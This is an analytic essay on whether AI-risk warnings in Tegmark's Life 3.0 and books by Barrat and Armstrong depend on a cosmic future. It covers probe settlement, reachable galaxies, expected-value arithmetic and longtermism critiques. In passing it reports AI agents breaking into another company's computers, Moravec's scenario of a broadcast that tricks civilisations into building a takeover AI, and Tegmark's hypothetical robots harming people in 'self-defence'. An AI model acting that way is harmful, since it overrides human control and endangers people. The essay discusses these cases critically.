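In 1984 the physicist Robert Forward worked out how a spacecraft could travel to another star without carrying fuel for the outward journey. A huge solar-powered laser would shine on a very light sail, and the light reflecting off the sail would push the craft. Forward calculated that people could reach Alpha Centauri, about four light-years away, in 40 years, travelling at an average of about a tenth of the speed of light.

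People are heavy, though, and so are their food, air and water. Tegmark would therefore send a seed probe, a robot just large enough to start a new civilisation from local materials. It would land on an asteroid or planet and build a large antenna to receive further instructions from home. The probe would not have to carry these instructions, which would travel at the speed of light and could include designs drawn up after it left. Once the settlement was large enough, it would build its own lasers and launch more probes.

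Human beings could follow as information. Tegmark says that about two gigabytes would specify a person's DNA, which is roughly right, since both sets of chromosomes together have about six billion letters and each takes two bits to record, or about 1.5 gigabytes in total. An AI could then grow a baby and raise it. He also imagines an AI assembling adults with all the memories of people back on Earth, but nobody can yet read a person's memories from their brain, let alone write them into another. Both proposals, he says, require people to have succeeded in giving the AI the goal of bringing humans, and the same probes could just as easily spread an AI that is indifferent to us.

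In Tegmark's example of how fast settlement could spread, a probe travels ten light-years to the next star at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years. The settlers then need ten years to build lasers and new probes. Each ten light-years therefore takes 30 years, so the edge of the settled region advances at a third of the speed of light. At that speed, they could cross the Milky Way, which is roughly 100,000 light-years wide, in about 300,000 years.

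The pace of settlement depends on both the speed of the probes and the time spent building. With Forward's slower sail, each step of ten light-years would take 100 years of travel and ten of building, so the edge would advance at an eleventh of the speed of light. Building time would matter far less on journeys between galaxies. A probe at half the speed of light would take five million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, which is about 2.5 million light-years away. These figures hold only if every probe arrives, stops safely and works. Stopping would be difficult because the new system would have no laser to slow the probe down.

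Tegmark also describes a quicker and nastier method, which he credits to the roboticist Hans Moravec. A civilisation broadcasts a message that tricks others into building a superintelligent machine, which then takes them over. The message travels at the speed of light, so in a given time it could reach 27 times the volume that settlers travelling at a third of that speed could. Tegmark warns people to be very suspicious of any transmissions from aliens. Of all his ideas about settling space, this comes closest to Barrat's story, in which an AI needs people's help to get started and then has no more use for them.

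Tegmark is more optimistic about what would happen if two expanding civilisations met. He thinks they would probably have reached the same technological limits, so neither could easily conquer the other. They could also share theorems and inventions without either losing anything. But this optimism is hard to reconcile with his claim that an advanced civilisation needs mainly matter, because two civilisations can't both use the same star. They might still keep the peace if they would lose more by fighting than they would gain from a star.

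### How many galaxies are within reach

The expansion of the universe limits how far even a perfect probe could go. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains the limit using the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion keeps accelerating. A light signal sent today could eventually reach places now up to 16.5 billion light-years away, but nothing further, because the space in between will grow too fast. People can see much further than they could travel, since light from the early universe has reached Earth from regions now 46.4 billion light-years away.

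The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share of the observable universe that anyone from Earth could reach is (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5 per cent. Tegmark says there are over 100 billion galaxies. If 100 billion are spread evenly through the observable universe, about 4.5 billion are within reach, close to the 4 billion that Armstrong and Sandberg calculated in *Eternity in Six Hours* for probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Better telescopes could raise the total by finding more faint galaxies, but they would not change the percentage.

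Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, the expansion will have cut off our Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies, from everything else, so settlers bound for other groups would have to leave before then. Those who had already reached other groups could carry on there, but settlers in different groups could never meet again. Ord warns that the standard model may be wrong. If the expansion does not keep accelerating, all these limits will need to be recalculated.

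Dark energy, which physicists think causes the universe's accelerating expansion, may also keep civilisations apart. According to SuperSummary's guide to the chapter, Tegmark says that civilisations far enough apart would never meet, and each would feel alone. By Ord's figures, two civilisations that set out towards each other today at nearly the speed of light could never meet if they started more than 33 billion light-years apart.

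### How many lives

Tegmark also considers the enormous number of people who could live in computer simulations and have pleasant, meaningful experiences. Bostrom made the best-known estimates of how many lives the reachable universe could hold. In *How big is the cosmic endowment*, he assumes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable for people or could be made so. He also assumes that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years and that each person lives for a century. If settlers reached 10²⁰ stars, they would have 10¹⁹ such planets. Each planet would support ten million successive generations of a billion people, or 10¹⁶ lives, for a total of 10³⁵ lives.

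Newberry (2021) estimates in *How many lives does the future hold?* that about 100 billion (10¹¹) people have ever lived. Bostrom's estimate is therefore a trillion trillion times that number. His estimate for minds running on computers, 10⁵⁸, is 10²³ times larger still.

The physics of expansion sets fairly firm limits on how many stars are within reach, but the rest of the calculation has no comparable support. Nobody knows how many planets people could adapt, or whether settlers would want to fill them. The total remains huge even under very pessimistic assumptions. If only one star in 1,000 had a usable planet, and each planet supported 100 million people for a million years, the total would still be 10²⁹. But if probes did not work, it would fall to whatever the solar system could support.

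### What the chapter adds to the case for care

The chapter raises the value of avoiding a catastrophe but adds nothing to the evidence that AI is dangerous. A superintelligence is no more likely to escape or to have the wrong goals because 4.5 billion galaxies are within reach. Suppose some precaution reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million. If 8 billion people would otherwise die, it saves 8,000 lives on average. If 10³⁵ future lives also depend on our survival, and they count as much as ours, it saves 10²⁹. A government that thought the precaution too expensive for 8,000 lives could hardly think so after counting the future ones.

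The second calculation has an obvious weakness: its numbers are so large that almost any precaution seems justified. Someone could defend closing every computer laboratory in the world, or opening many more, by claiming that doing so would change the odds by one in a trillion. Nobody can measure such a small change, or even be sure of its direction. The large number is therefore a reason to take the subject seriously, but it is little help in deciding what to do.

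Tegmark thinks people may be the only intelligent life, which gives us a further reason for care. SuperSummary reports that he believes we are alone in the cosmos, so the future of consciousness depends on us. In the Discover extract, he says only that we don't yet know whether we are. If other civilisations exist, they might bring life to some of the galaxies we failed to settle. The loss would then be smaller, but how much smaller would depend on whether they cared about anything we would recognise as good.

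### Extinction without technology

Tegmark also argues in this chapter for building advanced technology. He writes that humanity will go extinct if people don't keep improving it, and names an asteroid, a supervolcano and the heat of the ageing Sun as possible causes. He admits that technology could also bring extinction sooner. He still favours embracing it, "but proceeding not with blind faith in what we build".

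The three dangers act over very different timescales, and the Sun is the slowest and most certain. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, says that the Sun has brightened by 30 per cent since it formed and will brighten by another 10 per cent over the next billion years. It will swell to about 200 times its present radius in four to five billion years. Nautilus says that its fuel will run out in around six billion years. The extra heat could make the Earth uninhabitable long before then, but even a billion years is more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed.

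Asteroids and volcanoes could strike at any time, but they are much less certain to kill everyone. The impact that wiped out most of the dinosaurs happened 66 million years ago. If one of that size arrives every 100 million years or so, the chance in any century is about one in a million. Supervolcanoes erupt more often, but people with only stone tools survived the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago.

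The age of our species also gives a rough upper limit on the total risk from natural dangers. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years. If the annual risk of natural extinction had been one in 100,000, they would have had only a 5 per cent chance of lasting this long, so the real risk is probably lower. This reasoning isn't conclusive, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if humans had died out. But the fossil record shows that other mammal species typically last about a million years, which also suggests that extinction is rare over a few centuries.

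Tegmark is therefore right that humanity will eventually go extinct if it never improves its technology, but only the Sun makes this nearly certain, and that danger is far off. His argument is a reason not to give up technological progress forever, but it has very little bearing on whether people should build superintelligence in this century or wait for the next. At an annual risk of one in 100,000, waiting 100 years would add about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction. If people used that time to make an AI catastrophe one percentage point less likely, they would gain ten times as much as they lost.

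Waiting would also put little of the universe out of reach. Sending a signal a year later shortens its range of 16.5 billion light-years by about one light-year. This shrinks the reachable volume by about one part in 5.5 billion, or slightly less than one galaxy. A century's delay would therefore lose about 80 of the 4.5 billion reachable galaxies, which supports Bostrom's conclusion that safety matters far more than speed.

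Some settlers might even want to wait after they arrived before using the resources they found. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković note that the energy cost of certain computing steps falls with temperature, and that the universe is cooling. They estimate that a given amount of energy could eventually support up to 10³⁰ times as much computation as it does now. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would then gather its materials and save them for later. It would still have reason to gather them early, since stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone is using it, but it might not need to hurry to use them.

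Improving technology also doesn't require building superintelligence. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Deflecting a larger asteroid would be harder, but it would mainly require telescopes, rockets and enough warning. Surviving a supervolcano eruption might require ways to grow food without much sunlight. People could make progress on both problems without developing the most dangerous kinds of AI.

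A better argument for haste would start from nuclear war and engineered diseases. If they carried a one in 1,000 risk of extinction each year, a century's delay would mean a risk of nearly 10 per cent, and an AI that could prevent them might be worth some danger. But people created these dangers by improving their technology, so they are an odd addition to a list meant to show why we should continue improving it. The argument would also need evidence that AI would reduce these dangers more than it increased them, since an AI able to design medicines might also help someone design a disease.

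### What reviewers made of it

The historian Yuval Noah Harari reviewed the book for the Guardian, and Gulf News reprinted his review as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*. He thought Tegmark was "probably correct" to discuss the subject on a cosmic scale, since engineered life might one day spread through the galaxy. But he feared that many readers, perhaps most, would not follow Tegmark that far. Harari wrote that political systems barely manage to plan decades ahead, and that voters in 2017 had Donald Trump and Brexit to think about.

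Harari's objection concerns what persuades people, so it does not show that Tegmark is wrong. It is still a serious problem for a book that aims to involve the public in decisions about AI. Tegmark partly avoids this problem by not discussing the settlement of other galaxies until chapter 6, after he has covered jobs, weapons and laws, so readers who stop there have already read about most of the dangers.

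Impett was less patient with what he called "an excited discussion" of space colonisation. He complained that the book contains more detail about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine learning works. He also thought that Tegmark showed no interest in the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence, and treated the laws of physics as the only limit on our ambitions. Impett attributed this partly to Tegmark's training, since science popularisers are often cosmologists. Tegmark's profession can explain his choice of subject, but it doesn't make his calculations wrong. The complaint about practical difficulties is stronger, because starting from physical limits, as Tegmark does, makes it easy to overlook whatever might prevent people from reaching them.

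Kirkus Reviews called the book an "expert but often wildly speculative rumination", a description that fits chapter 6. Tegmark is an expert on black holes and the expansion of space, but he speculates when he describes robots that raise children on distant planets.

Reviewers also disagreed about whether the book was hopeful. Publishers Weekly found it both "exhilarating" and "demoralizing", because Tegmark foresaw an explosion of magnificent life that might not include humans. Physics Today's *The dangerous allure of advanced AI* considered Tegmark more optimistic than Stephen Hawking or Elon Musk but still read the book as a cautionary tale. A later review in the same magazine, *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, recalled the book as mostly about the ways a superintelligence "might be horrible to us".

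### What Tegmark says now

Tegmark's recent public statements are mainly about control of the Earth. In July 2026 he appeared on *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, from the US news programme Democracy Now!, after AI agents made by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. He compared humanity's future to a zoo, where the smarter species is outside the cages. He said humans might lose control of what happens "here on Earth" if millions or billions of smarter robots were running around the planet. He added that most AI company leaders expected AGI within about two years, though some thought it would take five.

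In October Tegmark spoke to the physicist and science communicator Brian Keating. According to InternetUA's *Superintelligent AI may become a new species* (2026), a report in Ukrainian, Tegmark said that AI could count as a new species because it can preserve its complexity and copy itself. He defined life in almost exactly the same way in *Life 3.0* (2017), where the definition left room for life to flourish across the cosmos in forms very unlike ours. He now uses it to ask whether people will remain masters of the Earth and, if not, why they should agree to that.

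He also gave Keating an example of how a conflict might begin. Robots decide to cover California with data centres, and people try to stop them from demolishing their homes. The robots treat the people as an obstacle and justify their response as self-defence. In chapter 6, a civilisation that needs more matter settles empty star systems, but the robots in this example want nearby land where people already live.

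Other appearances had a similar focus. He described the race between AI companies as a Greek tragedy in an interview with the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera, covered in Newsbomb's Greek report *Artificial intelligence is already out of control*. He said the companies' leaders know the dangers but don't trust one another enough to stop, so the rest of the world must help them. In November the Future of Life Institute released a podcast episode with him about swarms of rogue AI agents and the loss of control. The institute's recent projects include a "Pro-Human AI Declaration".

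None of this shows that he has given up his hopes for the cosmos. Journalists who have just reported a break-in by AI agents are unlikely to ask about space. He told the Guardian, in an undated remark quoted by MIT News, that controlled superintelligence could leave us limited by the laws of physics rather than by our own stupidity. Chapter 6 is based on the same idea, though he didn't mention space in the remark. At most, he seems to find the danger to people on Earth more useful to talk about when he wants the public to act quickly.

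In October 2025, Tegmark and others called for a prohibition on superintelligence that would last only until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Because the prohibition could be lifted, supporting it need not reverse his earlier vote to embrace technology. Someone who accepted everything in chapter 6 could sign the call, since even a wait of 1,000 years would put fewer than one in five million of the reachable galaxies out of range. A permanent ban would be harder for him to accept, because he relies on superintelligence to reduce the resources that settlement requires. Even under a permanent ban, people would have hundreds of millions of years to find another way to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

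## Whether the warnings depend on a cosmic future

Tegmark devotes a whole chapter to the settlement of the cosmos, while Barrat gives it half a sentence in his first chapter. But length alone doesn't show whether a warning depends on such a future. The table compares the three books on what is lost, who loses it, over what span of time, and what role space plays.

| | *Our Final Invention* | *Smarter Than Us* | *Life 3.0* |
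|---|---|---|---|
| What is lost? | Existing lives, and control over events | Control, then most of what people value, possibly including their lives | Lives, freedom and control on Earth, and the chance to fill the cosmos with conscious life |
| Who loses it? | Everyone alive when the machine acts | Everyone alive and the generations after them | People, and any conscious successors they might have had |
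| Over what span of time? | Decades | From the first powerful AI onwards, with no end date | From the next few years to billions of years |
| What part does space play? | It illustrates what the machine could do | Almost none | It is mainly a source of hope, but also a premise for how much today's decisions matter |

### If people never leave Earth

Humans might never leave Earth, because the journey is too dangerous or because nobody wants to go. People who think space settlement is a fantasy already assume this.

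Barrat's warning does not depend on a cosmic future. It requires a machine with intelligence, a goal and a use for the things people live on, and such a machine could exist even if nobody ever left Earth. Omohundro thought that most resources are in space, so a machine that could travel there might eventually get what it needed elsewhere, though it would still have to build its first spacecraft from material on Earth. A machine that could not travel would have only the Earth to use, which if anything makes Barrat's warning slightly stronger.

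Armstrong's examples also apply if humanity never leaves Earth. The spam filter would still kill everyone, and the AI that maximises happiness would still inject everyone. The fragility of value concerns a share rather than a total, so it doesn't depend on a cosmic future either. The "worthwhile and wonderful lives" in MIRI's description of the book could all take place on Earth, which should stay habitable for about another billion years.

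Tegmark's warning would lose more of its force without space settlement. In the Discover extract, he says that life may one day flourish throughout the cosmos, perhaps because of "decisions we make here on our little planet during our lifetime". Without settlement, those decisions could still affect everyone who will ever live, but on one planet and for a much shorter time. The dangers he describes would remain, because the Omega Team takes over the Earth and the AI in Conquerors kills people there. His fear that the universe might permanently "go back to sleep" would also still apply, since people don't have to visit a galaxy to find it beautiful.

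In his book, the prospect of settling space is at least as much a reason to build AI as a reason to fear it. Without that prospect, his case for building advanced technology weakens more than his case for being careful with it. If people can't leave Earth, technology could at best deal with the ageing Sun, one of the dangers he names, by shading the planet or moving it. He also values superintelligence because it would make settlement easier, and that benefit would be lost too.

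The argument that does fail is the one Bostrom made in *Astronomical Waste*, which takes a settled universe as its premise.

### Dangerous, or more important than anything else

An author can say AI is dangerous without saying it matters more than every other problem. The first claim requires a way for AI to do harm and some reason to think it might, while the second also requires a comparison with everything else people could work on. Barrat makes both claims within his first paragraph, where he calls AI a threat "greater than nuclear weapons or any other technology you can think of" and invites readers to join "the most important conversation humanity can have". In his author note, which readers have posted on Goodreads, Armstrong describes his surprise that people would pay him to work on "the most important" problems.

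About 8.2 billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, or 60 million over a century at that rate. By expected deaths alone, a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century is somewhat worse than malaria, and a 10 per cent chance is far worse. A reader could accept the lower figure and conclude that AI deserves a great deal of effort without putting it above every other cause.

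Barrat says nuclear weapons could kill "most" of the world's people, whereas AI could kill everyone. If a nuclear war killed 90 per cent of people, about 7.4 billion would die, and an AI that killed everyone would kill only about 11 per cent more. For someone who counts only people now alive, AI is therefore a greater danger than nuclear war mainly if an AI catastrophe is more likely.

Counting future people changes this comparison. The survivors of a nuclear war might recover, and their descendants might live on Earth for a very long time. Bostrom's assumptions about a settled planet apply equally well to Earth and give 10¹⁶ future lives. The deaths of the last 10 per cent of people would matter far more than the deaths of the first 90 per cent, because only extinction rules out a recovery and all the lives that would follow. This is a strong reason to rank extinction above other disasters,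 and it doesn't depend on anyone leaving the planet.

Nor does Baum need a cosmic future to rank AI above climate change, since his reason is that it might arrive sooner.

### When the cosmic figure changes a decision

The next table multiplies three reductions in the chance of extinction by three population sizes. The last column uses Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁵ biological human lives in a settled universe.

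| Cut in the chance of extinction | People alive now (8.2 billion) | Future lives on Earth (10¹⁶) | Future lives among the stars (10³⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 82 million | 100 trillion | 10³³ |
| One in 100,000 | 82,000 | 100 billion | 10³⁰ |
| One in a billion | About 8 | 10 million | 10²⁶ |

Suppose a government has a billion dollars to spend, either on health programmes that save one life for every $5,000 or on a project to make AI safer. The health programmes would save 200,000 people. If the AI project cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it is the better choice even for someone who counts only people alive today. If it cuts the chance by one in 100,000 or one in a billion, the health programmes are better by that measure, but the AI project is better once future lives on Earth are included. Adding future lives beyond Earth doesn't change which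 option is better in any of these cases.

At these prices, if only people alive today count, the AI project is a better choice than the health programmes when it cuts the chance of extinction by more than one in 41,000. If future generations on Earth also count, the threshold falls to one in 50 billion. The cosmic figure changes the decision only if the reduction is smaller still, too small for anyone to hope to detect.

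Counting future lives beyond Earth can't raise the budget much either. At $5,000 a life, the lives of people alive today would justify spending $410 billion to cut the risk by one percentage point. Future lives on Earth would justify spending thousands of years of the world's entire output, which is already more than anyone could pay.

The cosmic future would matter for choices about space, such as whether to launch seed probes and what they should carry. Tegmark's survey includes a question on whether life should spread into space, but readers can do very little about that now.

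The figure for Earth's future depends on people surviving for a billion years after one catastrophe is prevented. If the annual risk of extinction stayed at one in 1,000, they would last about another 1,000 years on average. A population of a billion with lives of a century would add only 10 billion people in that time, so reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save about 10 future lives instead of 10 million. Settling other planets could help because a single plague or asteroid would be less likely to kill everyone, though a hostile AI could presumably follow people wherever they went.

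### Tiny chances and huge numbers

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, observe that its recent defenders all appeal in some way to the future's astronomical scale. If these defenders are right, people should move a great deal of money and attention towards preventing existential catastrophes. The argument becomes troubling when it relies on a chance so small that only the future's scale makes it seem to matter.

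Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, heard an argument like this years before chatbots became popular and thought it was ridiculous. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with the philosopher Émile P. Torres, she says it came from someone who had attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. This person said that even if there were only a minute chance of creating a superintelligence, and a tiny chance that it would want to wipe us out, preventing that had to come first because so many people would live in the future.

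Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to create 10³⁵ happy lives if you give it to him. You think there is a one in 10²⁰ chance that he is telling the truth. The expected gain is then 10¹⁵ lives, far more than you could save by using the money in any other way, so it seems you should hand over the wallet. If you hesitate, he can promise more lives. Almost everyone agrees that this reasoning goes wrong somewhere, but they disagree about where.

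Part of the problem is that the probability is a guess. Nobody has counted how often strangers who claim secret powers keep their promises, so the chance could as easily be one in 10⁴⁰ as one in 10²⁰. At one in 10⁴⁰, the wallet is worth more than the expected reward.

Torres also objects on moral grounds, in passages that Brennan quotes and then disputes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Torres says longtermists would consider the deaths of 8 billion people a smaller tragedy than the "nonbirth of trillions and trillions of future people", and that this view could justify neglecting or harming people alive today. If the end is paradise, Torres asks, "what exactly is off the table for protecting and preserving this end?"

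Ozy Brennan, who is broadly sympathetic to effective altruists, replies that the people who worry about AI don't think the chance is tiny. They generally expect powerful AI well before 2100 and think it could easily go wrong. Brennan adds that hardly anyone has reorganised their life around a danger they consider a one-in-a-billion chance. This fits Barrat, who calls extinction likely, and Armstrong, who considers the danger too probable to dismiss. It doesn't show that Gebru misremembered her conversation, since one person can argue badly for a conclusion that others support with better arguments.

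Brennan also says that longtermist philosophers usually treat Pascal's muggings as paradoxes to be solved and not as advice. Someone who concludes that an atrocity would save the future should remember that people reason badly, and that a mistake in the reasoning is far more likely than a justified atrocity. Brennan thinks that in practice peace, health and education are good for both present and future people. Caring about people who don't exist yet is less strange than it sounds, because most of the people climate change will harm have not been born yet.

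Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled place to stop following such arguments. Ignoring every chance below some fixed size doesn't work. Suppose ten million people each give to a project that will cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Each donor cuts the risk by one in a billion. If all of them ignored chances that small, nobody would give, and an expected 82 million lives would be lost.

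A donor in that position knows that her contribution is a small part of something with a large effect. The mugger's victim has no such knowledge, and he assigns the story a low probability only because he finds it absurd. A defender of AI safety work therefore needs to show that the whole effort has a reasonable chance of helping, and a larger estimate of how many galaxies are at stake can't replace that evidence.

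### What the authors ask of their readers

The size of the stakes does not determine what each writer recommends. Tegmark counts the largest stakes of the three but is not the most cautious. Bostrom reasons that someone who counts a whole settled universe should accept a delay of millions of years for a little more safety, yet in 2017 Tegmark supported "embracing technology", with "caution, foresight and careful planning". Barrat counts only people on Earth, but he wants international inspectors.

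Barrat mostly asks readers to prepare, and says less about how. A textbook that reprints part of his first chapter includes a question for students about what actions he would probably propose, since the excerpt doesn't state any. In his review, Baum tried to supply what was missing, writing that people could either design safe AI or avoid designing dangerous AI. He suggested that a ban on high-frequency trading "might not be a bad place to start", and ruled out waiting until an AI got out of control and then fighting it.

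Armstrong asks for research, mainly in mathematics and moral philosophy, and the proceeds of his book went to MIRI's own research. Ben Goertzel, the AGI researcher who ran the 2011 conference poll with Barrat, praised Armstrong's clear writing but called some of his core ideas "highly unrealistic", including the idea of using moral philosophy to formalise human values for an AGI. His review is quoted in the comments on *“Smarter than us” is out!*.

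The three writers' views of technology explain these differences better than the stakes do. Tegmark thinks humanity will die out without better technology, and in 2017 he thought stopping its development was impossible. Someone who believes both will recommend steering technology even if the stakes are enormous. Barrat sees a race driven by profit and secrecy, so he wants someone to supervise it. Armstrong sees an unsolved technical problem, and the natural response is to pay people to solve it.

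In a passage quoted by Brennan, Torres accepts, as Tegmark does, that people would need advanced technology to escape the Earth before the Sun sterilises it. But Torres thinks technology is "far more likely to cause our extinction" first, and proposes slowing innovation or stopping it completely. Brennan objects that a great many people would die as a result, including premature babies and others who depend on medical technology. Tegmark and Torres make opposite recommendations because they disagree about what technology will do before the Sun sterilises the Earth.

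Tegmark's change of position is further evidence that the warnings do not depend on a cosmic future. By 2025 he was calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe. Since 2017, AI companies had come much closer to building it, while the size of the reachable universe had barely changed.

The stakes still matter somewhat, since someone who hopes to see life spread through the galaxy would lose more from a permanent ban than someone who only wants to survive.

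### Dreams of space and digital life

Gebru and Torres think the fear of AI and the hope for it have the same origin. They argued this in a 2024 paper, which DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, hopes of improving on the human body and mind, building superintelligence and settling space. Rationalists try to reason better, and their community grew up around Yudkowsky.

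In their paper, Gebru and Torres mainly criticise the race to build AGI. They trace the ideals behind it to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, partly because eugenicists developed transhumanism. They argue that AI companies use the language of "safety" to escape accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups. In the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they add that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Globaïa notes in a summary that not everyone associated with these ideologies accepts all of them, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

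In the Truthdig conversation, Torres extends the argument to people who fear AI. "Doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who want to build it quickly, both imagine people becoming digital, living forever and colonising space. Torres says they differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill us before that happens.

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some researchers in AI ethics think these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of work on existential risk. They also suspect that elites worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm that would affect them. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the threat of apocalypse has made people in these movements want to develop AGI first, rather than deterring them from developing it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls existential risk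 a "wishful worry", an imagined threat that draws attention away from urgent problems and helps a few people justify their control of the technology.

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in computational cosmology, makes a similar case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). In StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, he says the vision shared by technology billionaires comes down to "going to space and living forever". He thinks they have taken science fiction too literally. He also says MIRI doesn't give its employees retirement accounts because it thinks the end is near. If that is true, it suggests that people there are worried about their own lifetimes rather than distant galaxies.

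Becker's objections to AGI could weaken the books' warnings more than his objections to space settlement do. He is certain that there won't be a million people on Mars by 2050, because of the radiation, the poisonous compounds in the soil and the months it would take to get home in an emergency. If he is right, and the same difficulties defeat later attempts, people will stay on Earth, where the dangers in all three books remain. But he also says that intelligence isn't a single quantity that a machine can keep increasing, and that exponential trends always end. If this means that nobody can build a superintelligence, Barrat's and Armstrong's warnings no longer apply, whether or not people settle space.

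This second objection is the one that Barrat and Armstrong most need to answer. It works better against a rapid intelligence explosion than against the possibility of very capable machines, since one country can conquer another even though a country's power isn't a single quantity either.

### Contacts, hopes and arguments

Three claims are easy to confuse: that the authors shared institutions and sources, that they hoped for a cosmic future, and that their arguments depend on that hope.

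The claim about institutions and sources is largely true. MIRI published Armstrong's book, its director endorsed Barrat's, and Baum says Barrat discusses MIRI heavily. Barrat also quotes Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute, which Torres says shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Goertzel, whom Torres calls the leading modern cosmist, helped Barrat with his poll. But Goertzel found Armstrong's ideas about safety unrealistic, so people in these circles didn't all share his fears.

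Tegmark, Barrat and Armstrong differ much more in their hopes. Brennan lists four assumptions common to many arguments about AI in Silicon Valley: that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that minds descended from ours can and should spread across the stars. Tegmark accepts all four, and says the most inspiring scientific discovery is that life has so much unused potential. Barrat accepts the first three, but the spaceships in his first chapter belong to the machine that has killed everyone, and he argues against Kurzweil's plan to merge people with AI. Armstrong calculated how a civilisation could spread between galaxies, so he thought it was possible, but that doesn't necessarily mean he hoped for it. Given his research interests, he probably had some hope, though he kept it out of the arguments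 he wrote for general readers.

Barrat's and Armstrong's warnings do not depend on hopes for a cosmic future and would be just as strong if humans never left Earth. Tegmark relies on such a future when he claims that today's decisions could matter for trillions of years, but not when he claims that an AI could kill people or take control of the Earth.

### Motives that stay off the page

The critics' best answer is that an author may leave his motive out of a book. Armstrong knew how to work out the number of reachable galaxies but chose to write about spam filters. MIRI was trying to reach people who knew AI from films, and an account of everything its staff cared about might have lost their interest. Tegmark now talks mostly about the Earth when he wants the public to act. None of this is dishonest, but it means that an author's silence about space is weak evidence that he doesn't care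 about it.

A hidden motive can't make a sound argument unsound, but it might affect how hard an author looked for signs of danger and which ones he reported. Someone who believes that 10³⁵ lives are at stake also has reason to raise the alarm at a much lower probability than someone who counts only people alive today. A one in a million chance of extinction is an emergency to the first person, while to the second it means 8,200 expected deaths, which is serious but comparable with many other problems.

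Motives can also influence which problems get attention. If the people who pay for research and books care mostly about the far future, there will be more research and books about extinction than about discrimination or surveillance, even if every book is accurate. The critics have a strong point, though it doesn't apply equally to the three authors. Barrat, for example, also warns about crime, accidents and autonomous weapons.

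One way to look for a hidden premise is to ask whether an author's demands make sense without it. A conference, a body of inspectors and a few million dollars of research are worth paying for if they even modestly reduce the risk to people now alive. None of the three authors demands a sacrifice that only a cosmic future could justify, such as everyone giving up medicine. But this test depends on the probability of disaster, and an author's hopes might distort that estimate. Barrat's "likely" and Armstrong's "probable enough" are too vague to rule that out.

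Some people who fear extinction, such as Torres, don't want to settle the stars. In the passages Brennan quotes, Torres says that a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if" at the current rate of technological development. Brennan adds that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres spent years among longtermists, so this isn't an entirely independent opinion, but it shows that someone can reject a cosmic future and still fear the technology people are building.
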